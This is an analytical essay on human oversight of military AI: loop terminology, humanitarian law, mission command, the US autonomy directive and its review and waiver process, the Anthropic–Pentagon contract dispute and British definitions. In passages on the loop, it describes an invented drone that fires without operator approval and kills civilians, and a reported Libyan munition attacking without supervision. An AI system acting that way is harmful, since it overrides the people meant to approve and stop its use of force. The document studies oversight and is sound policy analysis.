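# Human oversight and mission command in military AI: how states define them and what this means for review and verification

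## What human oversight and mission command mean

Human oversight of military systems covers every way in which people direct, supervise, limit or answer for a weapon or its software. Governments have debated it since 2013, mainly because of autonomous weapon systems, which select and engage targets without further action by a human operator once activated. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons, and a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in Geneva does most of the work. In 2019 the group agreed that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies in full to autonomous weapons. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, found no general answer in the law to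 what people must do when they use such weapons. States adopted a common text in Geneva in September 2026, but they still define the human role differently.

An AI decision-support system recommends targets or actions to a human and does not fire weapons itself. The human formally decides, but how much of the decision they really make is an open question.

Mission command is a doctrine for commanding people, and it is much older than military AI. A superior states the aim and the limits, and subordinates choose the method. The doctrine comes up in debates about autonomous weapons because a commander who launches one also hands over choices within limits. Some officers think it applies to these weapons too, including Michael (2020) in *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

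### One attack, from the order to the assessment

Suppose a brigade commander orders a battalion to keep enemy armour from crossing a river before dawn. The battalion has loitering munitions, which are small expendable aircraft that circle an area, search it with sensors and dive into a target.

People shape this attack before anyone gives the order. Engineers, who knew nothing about this river, wrote the software and chose the target profile, the pattern of sensor readings that the software will treat as an armoured vehicle. The commander then decides that the battalion will use force and for what purpose, and the staff decide whether this weapon suits this place. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, regards the decision about whether the weapon is suitable as the most critical choice in operational planning, a stage she thinks gets too little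 attention. The staff also find out who lives near the crossing and set the mission parameters: the type of target, the area, the length of the flight and the number of engagements.

An operator then activates and launches the munition, which may be the last human action the attack needs. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, reports that the anti-personnel models she and a colleague examined can stay airborne for between 15 minutes and six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. The operator therefore launches without knowing the precise target. The surroundings partly trigger the strike, when something under the aircraft matches the profile, so the decision to use force rests on assumptions about what the riverbank will look like later in the night.

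At target selection, an operator can see the image and approve or reject the target if the data link works and the battalion has set the weapon up that way, but not if the enemy has jammed the link. During the engagement, some designs let an operator break off the dive in the final seconds. Afterwards, people assess what the munition hit and decide whether to strike again. If it hit the wrong thing, they try to find out why, which depends on records. Boulanin and colleagues treat the ability to trace a weapon's operation and effects back to particular people as a condition of respecting the law, because nobody can assign responsibility for a violation without it.

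### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms describe only the late part of this sequence. When a human is in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. When a human is on the loop, the weapon engages unless a person stops it. When the human is out of the loop, nobody can intervene after activation.

In practice, the difference between a human "in" the loop and a human "on" the loop is what happens when the operator does nothing. Trabucco's essay for the Modern War Institute opens with an invented case in which a drone requests authorisation to strike a vehicle that will reach a residential area in fifteen seconds. With the time almost gone and the operator still deciding, the drone fires without having received approval or refusal, killing six noncombatants. The request for approval makes the operator appear to be in the loop. But a system that fires unless told not to puts the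 operator on the loop at best, and when there are only a few seconds to intervene, that differs little from being out of the loop.

Navies began to automate air defence in the 1960s because crews could not react fast enough to low-flying missiles, and SIPRI estimates that 89 states now operate such systems. According to Bode, the operators became passive supervisors of machinery they only partly understood. They have little to do for long stretches and then a couple of seconds to judge a target. She connects these conditions with the shooting down of three airliners (in 1988, 2014 and 2020) and with two friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These cases show that a person can hold the formal power to approve or stop an attack and be in no position to use it well. We can't infer from them how often operators get it right, because they were selected for having gone wrong.

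The right label for a weapon can also change. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition, to attack without human supervision the year before. The manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator carries out every mission, but it had earlier advertised "autonomous and manual modes". If the same munition can work either way, "in the loop" describes a setting that a unit can change, and an outsider who examines the hardware learns little about how the unit used it in a particular attack.

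Decision-support software always has a human in the loop, at least nominally, and the problem here is more psychological. Bode points to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own reasoning, and to action bias, a preference for doing something over doing nothing. Trabucco suggests that an operator may also respond differently to a 95 percent chance that a target is hostile than to a one-in-twenty chance that it isn't, though the two are equivalent.

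### Control and judgment

Diplomats often use "human control" and "human judgment" as if they meant the same thing. Human control is the power to direct, limit or stop a system or its effects. Human judgment is a person's assessment, possibly made long before the attack, of whether and how force may be used. An operator who has an abort button but a blank screen has control but no information on which to base a judgment. A naval planner who studies a stretch of sea for a week, finds no civilian shipping and then launches a missile that nobody can recall has exercised considerable judgment but gives up control of the missile at launch.

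The U.S. Marine Corps' *Command and Control* (*MCDP 6*, 1996), which the Corps still lists as current, describes judgment as a purely human skill, beyond any artificial intelligence of the time. The passage was written with the expert systems of the 1990s in mind, so it is weak evidence about present software. But it is a fair guide to what soldiers mean by judgment: using experience and intuition to fill the gaps in what they know, until they understand both what is happening and why.

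Controlling a machine, by steering it or calling it back, also differs from controlling its effects, by restricting where, when and against what it can do harm. The unrecallable missile may have quite narrow effects if it responds only to the signature of a warship, in an empty patch of ocean, for twenty minutes. A pilot may steer a drone perfectly and still be unable to confine the blast of a heavy bomb in a crowded street. Mission parameters limit effects, but only reliably while the assumptions behind them hold, and civilians may fill a field within hours of it being empty.

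### What the law requires

The rule of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Combatants who are out of the fight, such as those who are wounded or surrender, are also protected. The law also forbids attacks with a weapon that the attacker cannot aim at a specific military objective, or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. At the river, even a munition that can tell a tank from a tractor could therefore break the law by striking a tank whose crew are trying to surrender.

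Proportionality forbids an attack when the attacker may expect civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". An attack that kills civilians can therefore still be lawful. The rule gives no formula for comparing civilian harm with military advantage, so someone has to weigh them, and the balance can change while a munition is in the air. For example, destroying a tank gives the attacker much less advantage once the only bridge it could use to cross a river is gone.

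Precautions are duties of care before and during an attack. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. This duty to cancel is hard to meet when the commander can no longer reach the weapon. The commander therefore seems to need either a working link to the weapon or an attack so tightly confined that the need to cancel is very unlikely to arise.

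Boulanin and colleagues found two readings among states and experts of how much of this a human must do in person. On the first, IHL regulates effects, so a military may use any mix of people and machines as long as the expected and actual results are lawful. On the second, the law also requires humans to make the evaluations. I think the best textual argument for the second reading is that words like "expect" and "anticipate" seem to presuppose somebody who does the expecting. A defender of the first can answer that the commander did the expecting at launch, and the dispute is then about how old and how general an expectation may be.

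In a legal review, a state examines whether it can lawfully use a new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires every state that has joined it to conduct these reviews. A weapon is unlawful in itself if a treaty bans it by name, if it is of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering, if it by nature strikes soldiers and civilians alike, or if it may cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. A weapon that passes these tests can still be used unlawfully. Boulanin and colleagues think it would most likely be unlawful to use an autonomous weapon whose behaviour and effects people cannot sufficiently foresee.

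### The 2013 proposal

A British non-governmental organisation that shares its name with that treaty article, Article 36, put forward the best-known standard for the human role in 2013. It called the standard meaningful human control. As the Modern War Institute essay reproduces it, the proposal has three elements:

- **Information.** The operator and the planners need adequate knowledge of the target area, the aims of the mission, the immediate and longer-term effects of the weapon, and the reason why any specific object has come up as a target.
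- **Action.** A human operator must start the attack by a positive act.
- **Accountability.** Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

Trabucco argues that the first element adds nothing because the law already requires the information. In her view, the second gives up the speed that makes an autonomous weapon worth having, and the third applies after the event and does not change how the system behaves.

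The first objection seems overstated to me. The proposal requires knowing why the software picked out one particular truck, and planners can study an area thoroughly without learning that. Her second objection is about military usefulness, and she grants that a positive act would count as meaningful control. A different weakness of the proposal is that the word "attack" is ambiguous. If launching a loitering munition starts the attack, one button press satisfies the second element for the next six hours. But if each dive is an attack, the same weapon fails that element unless somebody approves each dive.

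### Mission command

Armies faced a version of this problem long before they had software, because commanders had to direct fights they couldn't see. After Napoleon beat the Prussians at Jena in 1806, reformers in the Prussian army came to accept that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of that staff in 1857, held that no plan was reliable beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. He wanted commanders to issue only the most essential orders and leave tactical details to the people on the spot. The German army wrote the idea into its regulations in 1888, and it became known as *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics".

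The U.S. Army's current manual, *Mission Command* (2019), defines the modern version as an approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation". It has seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and the end state the commander wants, and soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. A mission order gives the result to achieve but not the method. Disciplined initiative is a duty to depart from orders that no longer fit events, within the limits of the commander's intent. The other principles require risk acceptance because subordinates who act on their own will sometimes be wrong.

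In *Creating Effective Command and Control*, a chapter of its manual, the Marine Corps explains that intent matters because a mission consists of a task and a reason for it, and the reason may still hold after events make the task pointless.

The Army's example is a letter that Ulysses S. Grant wrote to William T. Sherman in April 1864, during the American Civil War. Grant wanted Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army, push as far as he could into enemy country and damage the resources there that fed the war. Grant wrote that he would not lay down a plan of campaign but would "leave you free to execute it in your own way", though he asked to see Sherman's plan as early as possible. Sherman sent it within a week, with a promise to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or Nathaniel Banks, another Union general. The superior thus states an aim and checks that the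 subordinate has understood it before leaving him to carry it out.

Under detailed command, Grant would have prescribed the roads, the dates and the halts. The U.S. Marine Corps describes detailed command as an attempt to create certainty, in which information travels up to a single decision-maker, explicit orders travel down, and subordinates obey. This is slow, and it breaks down when communications fail. Mission command is meant to reduce the amount of certainty a force needs. No commander relies purely on either. The U.S. Army tightens control for operations that need close timing, such as air assaults, and loosens it for a pursuit. Its manual lists the level of trust and the degree of legal and ethical ambiguity among the things a commander should weigh when deciding how tightly to control an operation.

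Delegation has one firm limit in both services. Commanders can hand over authority, but they remain responsible for what their subordinates do with it.

### How good is the historical case?

Several writers think it is largely a myth that mission command was responsible for Germany's victories. An essay in Task & Purpose, an American military news site, argues that German command in the First World War was authoritarian by default and that the period of real *Auftragstaktik* lasted only a few months. Task & Purpose's *4 Myths Of Mission Command Everyone Should Reconsider* adds that the Wehrmacht did not apply the idea at every level in the Second World War. According to an article in the Canadian Army's Line of Sight (2022), German commanders kept closer control than the usual account suggests by leading from the front, partly to guard against the weaknesses of delegation. The meaning of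 the term is also disputed. The Australian Army Research Centre cites the historian Marco Sigg, who speaks of "interpretation anarchy".

*The Trouble with Mission Command* (Hill and Niemi, 2017) disputes the general claim that decentralised armies win. It argues that the Macedonian phalanx and the Roman maniple worked because nobody inside the formation made independent decisions, and that the drilled musketeers of Maurice of Orange and Gustavus Adolphus also gained from tighter control. Hill and Niemi add that talent is scarce, so delegation leaves many decisions to mediocre officers. They propose "flexive command", which gives each decision to whoever best understands the situation and can still act in time, regardless of rank.

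The reply is that serious doctrine never claimed that delegation always works. The Marine Corps placed both methods on a spectrum in 1996. In its 2019 revision, the U.S. Army stopped using "mission command" as a name for command and control in general, and it acknowledges that the unfettered German style is a legend. Its example is the advance through the Ardennes in May 1940, when junior leaders ignored their assigned routes and jammed the columns, and General von Kleist threatened the death penalty. A few days later, those leaders acted on their own at the river Meuse, as the army needed them to.

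That answers much of the criticism, but not all. Hill and Niemi had objected to the earlier manual's statement that "the patterns of military history point to the advantages of mission command", and the 2019 text keeps it. There are also problems in practice. In the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, General Townsend, then head of the Army's training command, admitted that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere". The evidence supports a more modest claim, that delegation helps when communications are poor and the person on the spot sees more than headquarters does.

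Both conditions can change with technology. Hill and Niemi expected autonomous systems to appear first at the tactical level, working together at a speed no junior officer could match, and predicted that this would push meaningful control up the chain of command. If they are right, the planners who choose the weapon and set its parameters will make most of the judgments that matter, hours before anything reaches the river.

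## The United States: "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States had a written policy on autonomous weapons before the Geneva debate began. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is an internal order about what the department's staff must build into an autonomous weapon, how they must test it and who must approve it. It does not ban these weapons or require a human to approve each target.

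The directive may soon be replaced, or may already have been. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what would offset the risks if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgment over the use of force. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. The secretary must notify the defense committees of Congress within 30 days of any change, but the notice need not be public. Until a new version appears, the 2023 text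 is the one to use.

### What counts as autonomous

The directive classifies weapons by what the operator does, regardless of how sophisticated the software is. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage ...". The 2012 version had "human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it at the time. Dropping "human" seems to change nothing, because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

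Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised". They pick their own targets, but an operator can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. Its software may find and track possible targets, suggest them to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the weapon to them, as long as the operator decides what to engage.

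Whether a weapon is classed as semi-autonomous or autonomous depends largely on what counts as a "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as one, but a model of tank does not. The same unmodified munitions are therefore semi-autonomous if the battalion at the river sends them against a column it has seen on the approach road, but autonomous if it sends them to look for any armoured vehicle near the crossing. The Just Security essay suggests that the categories may be too coarse to handle different kinds of target group.

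The semi-autonomous category also includes homing missiles that lock on after launch. For these, the directive relies on tactics. Crews must fire in a way that maximizes the chance that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. Whether the missile attacks the targets the operator selected therefore depends on how well the crew predicts what the seeker will find.

A weapon's classification also depends on how the service intends to use it. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes counts as autonomous for the purposes of approval. But a weapon whose software could select targets appears to count as semi-autonomous if the service intends to use it only with an operator selecting them, since the directive's flow chart includes a question about intended use. The regional and functional commanders who employ such a weapon must then not use or modify it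 in any other way without new approval. Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can therefore depend on an instruction about use, which an outsider cannot see in the hardware.

The directive's exclusions include cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms and any system that is not a weapon. The last exclusion probably applies to most decision-support software. If a missile's own software suggests targets, the semi-autonomous category covers it, but a separate program that merges intelligence and recommends targets to a headquarters is hard to describe as a weapon system. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for closing this gap by treating the whole "AI-enabled kill chain" as a weapon.

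### The human judgment clause

The directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary defines "fielding" and "operator" but not "judgment" or "appropriate".

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains "appropriate" by citing a paper that the U.S. government wrote for the Geneva talks in August 2018. According to that paper, the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, domains of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The primer adds that judgment means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to employ the weapon, rather than manual control of it. On this reading, a commander who studies a valley and sends munitions into it for an hour may have exercised all the judgment the directive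 requires before launching the first one.

Many people believe the policy is stricter than it is. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complained that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders keep citing a requirement for a human in the loop that does not exist. He is well placed to judge this, since he was a Pentagon official when he presented the 2023 revision to reporters.

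Other provisions partly specify what the clause requires. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time, an area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator. The interface must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, and give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off. People who authorise, direct or carry out an attack must use "appropriate care" and obey the law of war and their rules of engagement. The directive also incorporates the department's 2020 AI ethical principles, which call for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

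*Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, says the US directive requires commanders and operators to remain able to intervene in the system and override it when necessary. The directive's text seems weaker than that. Its definition of an autonomous weapon includes weapons that nobody can override after activation, and officials may approve them. Its principle about deactivation doesn't specify who must do the deactivating, so a munition that aborts by itself when it drifts out of its area might satisfy the principle.

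### Testing

Developers must check the hardware and software and then test the whole weapon in realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts to it. The Department of Defense also requires testers to look for unanticipated behaviour and to confirm that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly on new data. If engineers later change the software, testers must show that the critical safety features still work. The Congressional Research Service notes that machine learning can also make this check necessary if it changes how the system operates.

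The directive's idea of failure covers human error, jamming, decoys and surprises on the battlefield as well as malfunctions, which is sensible given the air defence accidents that Bode studied. But the directive sets no threshold for acceptable risk. Staff must reduce the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the glossary explicitly rejects achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. One of the under secretaries must oversee research priorities that include "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", so the drafters evidently expected such thresholds to exist one day.

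### Who has to approve, and who can skip it

An autonomous weapon outside the exempt classes needs senior approval twice, in addition to the usual procurement steps. The first comes before formal development, from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They examine whether the design and plans allow appropriate human judgment, keep the weapon within its limits of time and area, and account for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also need a preliminary legal review.

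The second approval comes before fielding, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research chief. The three officials check that tests have shown the system works as designed, that operators have adequate training, that someone is monitoring for changes in the environment or the data, and that the lawyers have completed their review. A working group from several Pentagon offices collects the material for them.

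Prototypes in operational use count as fielded, so they need the second review too. A weapon also needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. If they approved a munition for attacking tanks in open desert, for example, it would probably need a new review before a service used it against trucks in a city.

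Four classes of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, against sudden or massed attacks, and that engage only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people);
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel;
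- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel.

The judgment clause, the testing duties and the legal review still apply to all of these. The second class is essentially air and missile defence. The drafters treated an operator who can intervene as a sufficient safeguard for that class, but Bode's cases give some reason to doubt that it is.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. A waiver does not remove the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. Congress has since added reporting duties. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, part of the defence act for fiscal 2026, requires the secretary to report waivers, and an earlier act requires annual reports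 through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

The public learns much less. A Pentagon spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) would not comment on the review of any particular weapon, and senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing lethal autonomous weapons. So outsiders cannot tell how many weapons the reviewers have approved or whether they have ever refused one.

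The 2023 revision mostly made this process easier to follow. The directive grew from 15 pages to 24 (Breaking Defense, 2023) and added the flow chart and the working group, but no major new limits on development. Horowitz told reporters that the new text "doesn't change the approval requirements" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

The reviewers may soon have more to do, because Hegseth announced plans on 30 September 2026 for an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that its planners want it to start operating by 1 October 2027, with "service-like authorities" that still need action by Congress. The 2023 directive makes the military departments, the defence agencies and one combatant command, Special Operations,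 responsible for designing and testing weapons and submitting them for review. A revised version would have to specify whether the new command has the same duties.

### Commander's intent without mission command

Much of this resembles the doctrine in the U.S. Army's manual. A commander decides to use force, sets the aim and the limits, and stays responsible, while the weapon finds targets within those limits. The reviewers ask whether a weapon will act consistently with "commander and operator intent". The definition of an unintended engagement includes collateral damage beyond what fits the "commander's intent". Both documents also allow some chance of error, since any action carries it.

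The directive never mentions mission command, and it differs from mission command when circumstances change in ways the plan did not anticipate. A lieutenant should then use disciplined initiative, but the directive requires a weapon to stop or seek operator input. It also does not require a munition to recognize that attacking the enemy's tanks no longer matters because the bridge they needed to cross has been destroyed. This is closer to what the Marine Corps calls detailed command, except that the individual targets are not specified in advance.

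Commanders also have less freedom than the judgment clause suggests. They must use an autonomous weapon in ways consistent with its design, testing and approval, so three officials in Washington set the limits of what a brigade commander can delegate to it. Hill and Niemi predicted that autonomy would move control up the chain of command, and the senior review does this before any battle starts. Michael and other officers have applied mission command to machines, but the theory of delegation they add is not in the Pentagon's policy.

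### Why Washington rejects "human control"

In Geneva, the United States has turned its preference for judgment over control into a legal position. At the GGE's meeting of 2 to 6 March 2026, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of either "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control", covering a weapon's life from design to use. Mako and Al-Thani report for the Lieber Institute that the U.S. delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

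They find that the United States makes three arguments in every intervention. The first is that existing law requires human judgment where it matters, in distinction, proportionality and precautions. The second is that a fixed control standard would put states that follow it at a disadvantage against enemies that do not. The third is that people remain accountable throughout the weapon's life, so the important question is who must answer for the attack.

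The first argument is half right. American diplomats can fairly deny that the law contains a standard of "human control", given the gap that Boulanin and colleagues found in it. But the same gap makes it harder to claim that existing law is enough, because if the law leaves the human role open, states that want it settled have a reason to write something new.

The second argument depends on what a control standard would require. Mako and Al-Thani suggest that a rigid standard could force operators to stay in "constant manual mode". That would be crippling, but the 2013 proposal for meaningful human control does not require operators to steer weapons. In Mako and Al-Thani's own example, an operator on a destroyer in the Red Sea must exercise judgment before a semi-autonomous munition engages a suspected hostile vessel, which would probably already satisfy most versions of human control. Defence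 against a large salvo of missiles supports the American position better, because nobody has time to approve each shot.

Trabucco's objection to the 2013 proposal also applies to accountability, which comes after the event. The prospect of answering for an attack may make commanders more careful beforehand, but even a careful commander can't call back a munition without a link to it.

The counter-proposal also differs from the Pentagon's own rule, whose judgment clause covers what designers must make possible, whereas "good faith human judgement and care" describes how a person should behave. Good faith is a matter of honesty, so a commander who sincerely believes that a badly tested weapon will hit only tanks is acting in good faith. Any duty to find out how the tests went would presumably have to come from "care". Neither good faith nor care requires him to see the target or be able to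 stop the attack.

The United States accepts control as an engineering goal. Three months after the March session, the White House memorandum required AI for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it defined controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Many of the states that want a treaty could accept that definition. But the United States resists an international rule that would let others hold it to such a standard in every attack.

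### Is there a floor under "appropriate"?

Critics of the American standard worry that officials could call almost any level of human involvement appropriate. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns about these weapons. Mako and Al-Thani are more sympathetic to Washington, but they fear that the standard could become "more formal than substantive" in future wars.

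The United States replies that no single threshold fits all systems. A counter-drone defence under heavy attack, for example, may need less human input in the moment than a loitering munition over a dense city. This is surely correct, and it is a good argument against requiring the same level of control everywhere. But it is not an argument against setting a minimum, because the level of control can vary between systems without falling below that minimum in any of them.

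The directive excludes weapons that users could not confine in time and space, and weapons with interfaces that trained operators could not understand. But the limits only have to match what the commander and operator intend. If a commander wants a weapon to search for and attack targets across a whole province for two days, nothing in the judgment clause makes those limits too wide. The law of war might, or the three senior officials might refuse to approve the weapon for that use. Their refusal would depend on their good sense, because the text does not require it, and without public records of the reviews, outsiders cannot judge how reliable that protection is.

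Mako and Al-Thani would keep the flexible standard but add minimum protocols for review, systems that can better explain their output, and tiers of control with stricter requirements for high-risk functions. Tiers seem the most promising of these safeguards because they directly address the American objection. A state could require very little human input for shooting down missiles at sea and much more for attacks on people in towns. Mako and Al-Thani were partly motivated by reports from Gaza that officers approved AI-generated targets too quickly to scrutinize them properly, though they acknowledge that Israeli systems and rules of engagement differ from American ones.

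### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

In early 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, tried to limit by contract how the Pentagon could use them. It was willing to adapt its usage policies but refused to permit mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them yet.

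The Pentagon wanted unrestricted access. Its new policy required AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Accounts differ over who was trying to change the terms. According to Arms Control Today, Anthropic rejected contract changes that removed existing safeguards, while Mako and Al-Thani write that the Pentagon resisted additional restrictions. In either case, the dispute over weapons was largely about future uses, since the Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon.

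When Anthropic refused, the government designated it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon that referred to existing policy requirements for human control.

The government had relied on a different law for each designation, and the courts reached different results. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in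 mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), so the second designation seems to have still been in force at the start of December. The rulings concern retaliation and supply-chain security and do not settle how much human judgment an autonomous weapon needs.

Meanwhile the White House had made its side of the argument general policy. The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* links this clause to the Anthropic dispute. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets the memorandum as an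 order to end contracts with AI companies that wish to limit government use. The memorandum's wording is a little narrower. It applies to companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy, and agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year.

The government has a reasonable case against letting vendors set their own limits on how the military uses their products. Voters can remove a president but not a company's board, and troops would be in danger if a supplier could switch off a system during an operation. A unit using three vendors' models might also have to work under three sets of rules. But declining in advance to sell a product for one purpose is different from disabling it after the sale, so the danger of a shutdown is a weak reason to forbid such refusals. The developer may also know more than anyone else about how its model fails.

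The two sides' positions on the substance were fairly close. Under Directive 3000.09, officials may not field a new autonomous weapon until tests have shown that it works well enough, unless the deputy secretary waives the review, and Amodei objected that frontier models did not work well enough. They disagreed about who should decide that. "Any lawful use" places little outside limit on the Pentagon, because American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons and the law of war leaves the human role largely open. In practice the specific limits come from the directive, which the Pentagon wrote, can partly waive and has orders to rewrite.

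Congress could set the standard itself instead of leaving it to the Pentagon, but so far it has mostly asked to be notified of changes and waivers. In 2026 a Senate panel approved a bill that would put the human judgment clause into law, Arms Control Today reports. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill does not specify what human judgment would look like. If the bill became law, a future defense secretary could not delete the clause but would still decide what satisfies it.

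## The United Kingdom and France: where full autonomy begins

Under the American directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and armies already own many such weapons. Britain and France have at times reserved the term "fully autonomous" for much more capable machines. Both governments have also renounced fully autonomous weapons, so how much they have given up depends on how they define the term.

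### A machine that could take a mission order

The earlier British definition came from doctrine on drones. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a 2017 manual from the UK Ministry of Defence that followed its *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), described an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". The system would act to bring about a desired state, based on that understanding and on what it perceived around it. Its overall activity would be predictable, but its individual actions might not be.

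An officer who receives a mission order has to do much the same. The superior can predict the general result but not the steps. When Grant wrote to Sherman in April 1864, he knew Sherman would go after Johnston's army, but not by which roads. By the 2017 standard, a weapon is autonomous only if it could understand and carry out an order like Grant's. A munition that stays inside an area and attacks whatever matches a stored profile isn't autonomous, because it operates within set limits without having to understand a commander's intent.

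The manual called such weapons automated. They respond to their sensors by following programmed rules, and anyone who knows the rules can supposedly predict what they will do. By this definition, most of the real weapons discussed in the Geneva debate were not autonomous and so fell outside it. Israel's Harpy NG can circle for up to nine hours in search of enemy radars and attack them with no further human action, but it would count as automated because it cannot understand the purpose of the attack. So would Germany's MANTIS air defence guns and Britain's own Brimstone missile, although one of Brimstone's modes meets the American definition of autonomy.

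In 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence called the UK's definition "out of step" with how most other governments and organisations understood autonomy. Critics also complained that it postponed the subject indefinitely, since nobody could say when, or whether, a machine would understand intent. A government could promise never to build such a machine without giving up anything it owned or planned to buy.

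The line between automated and autonomous was also less clear than the manual suggested. A weapon's behaviour depends on its surroundings as well as its rules, and a city street produces situations that the programmers didn't foresee. With machine learning, nobody writes the rules. A missile that has learned to recognise tanks from thousands of images doesn't follow explicit instructions, but it doesn't understand its commander's purpose either, so it fits neither category.

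Still, the British definition has some merit. The American one puts a gun that shoots down incoming rockets in the same class as a munition that searches for targets over a town. A machine that interpreted its commander's purpose would also raise a problem that neither of those weapons does, because it could misunderstand that purpose. But a definition written for such a machine is a poor boundary for rules about the weapons armies have now.

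### "Context-appropriate human involvement"

The UK Ministry of Defence later withdrew the manual and replaced it with a broader doctrine on air power. The more important change came in June 2022, when the ministry published its AI policy, *Ambitious, Safe and Responsible*. The ministry did not rule out AI in weapons, but it insisted on "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". This involvement could be live supervision or control through the operating parameters that people set for the weapon.

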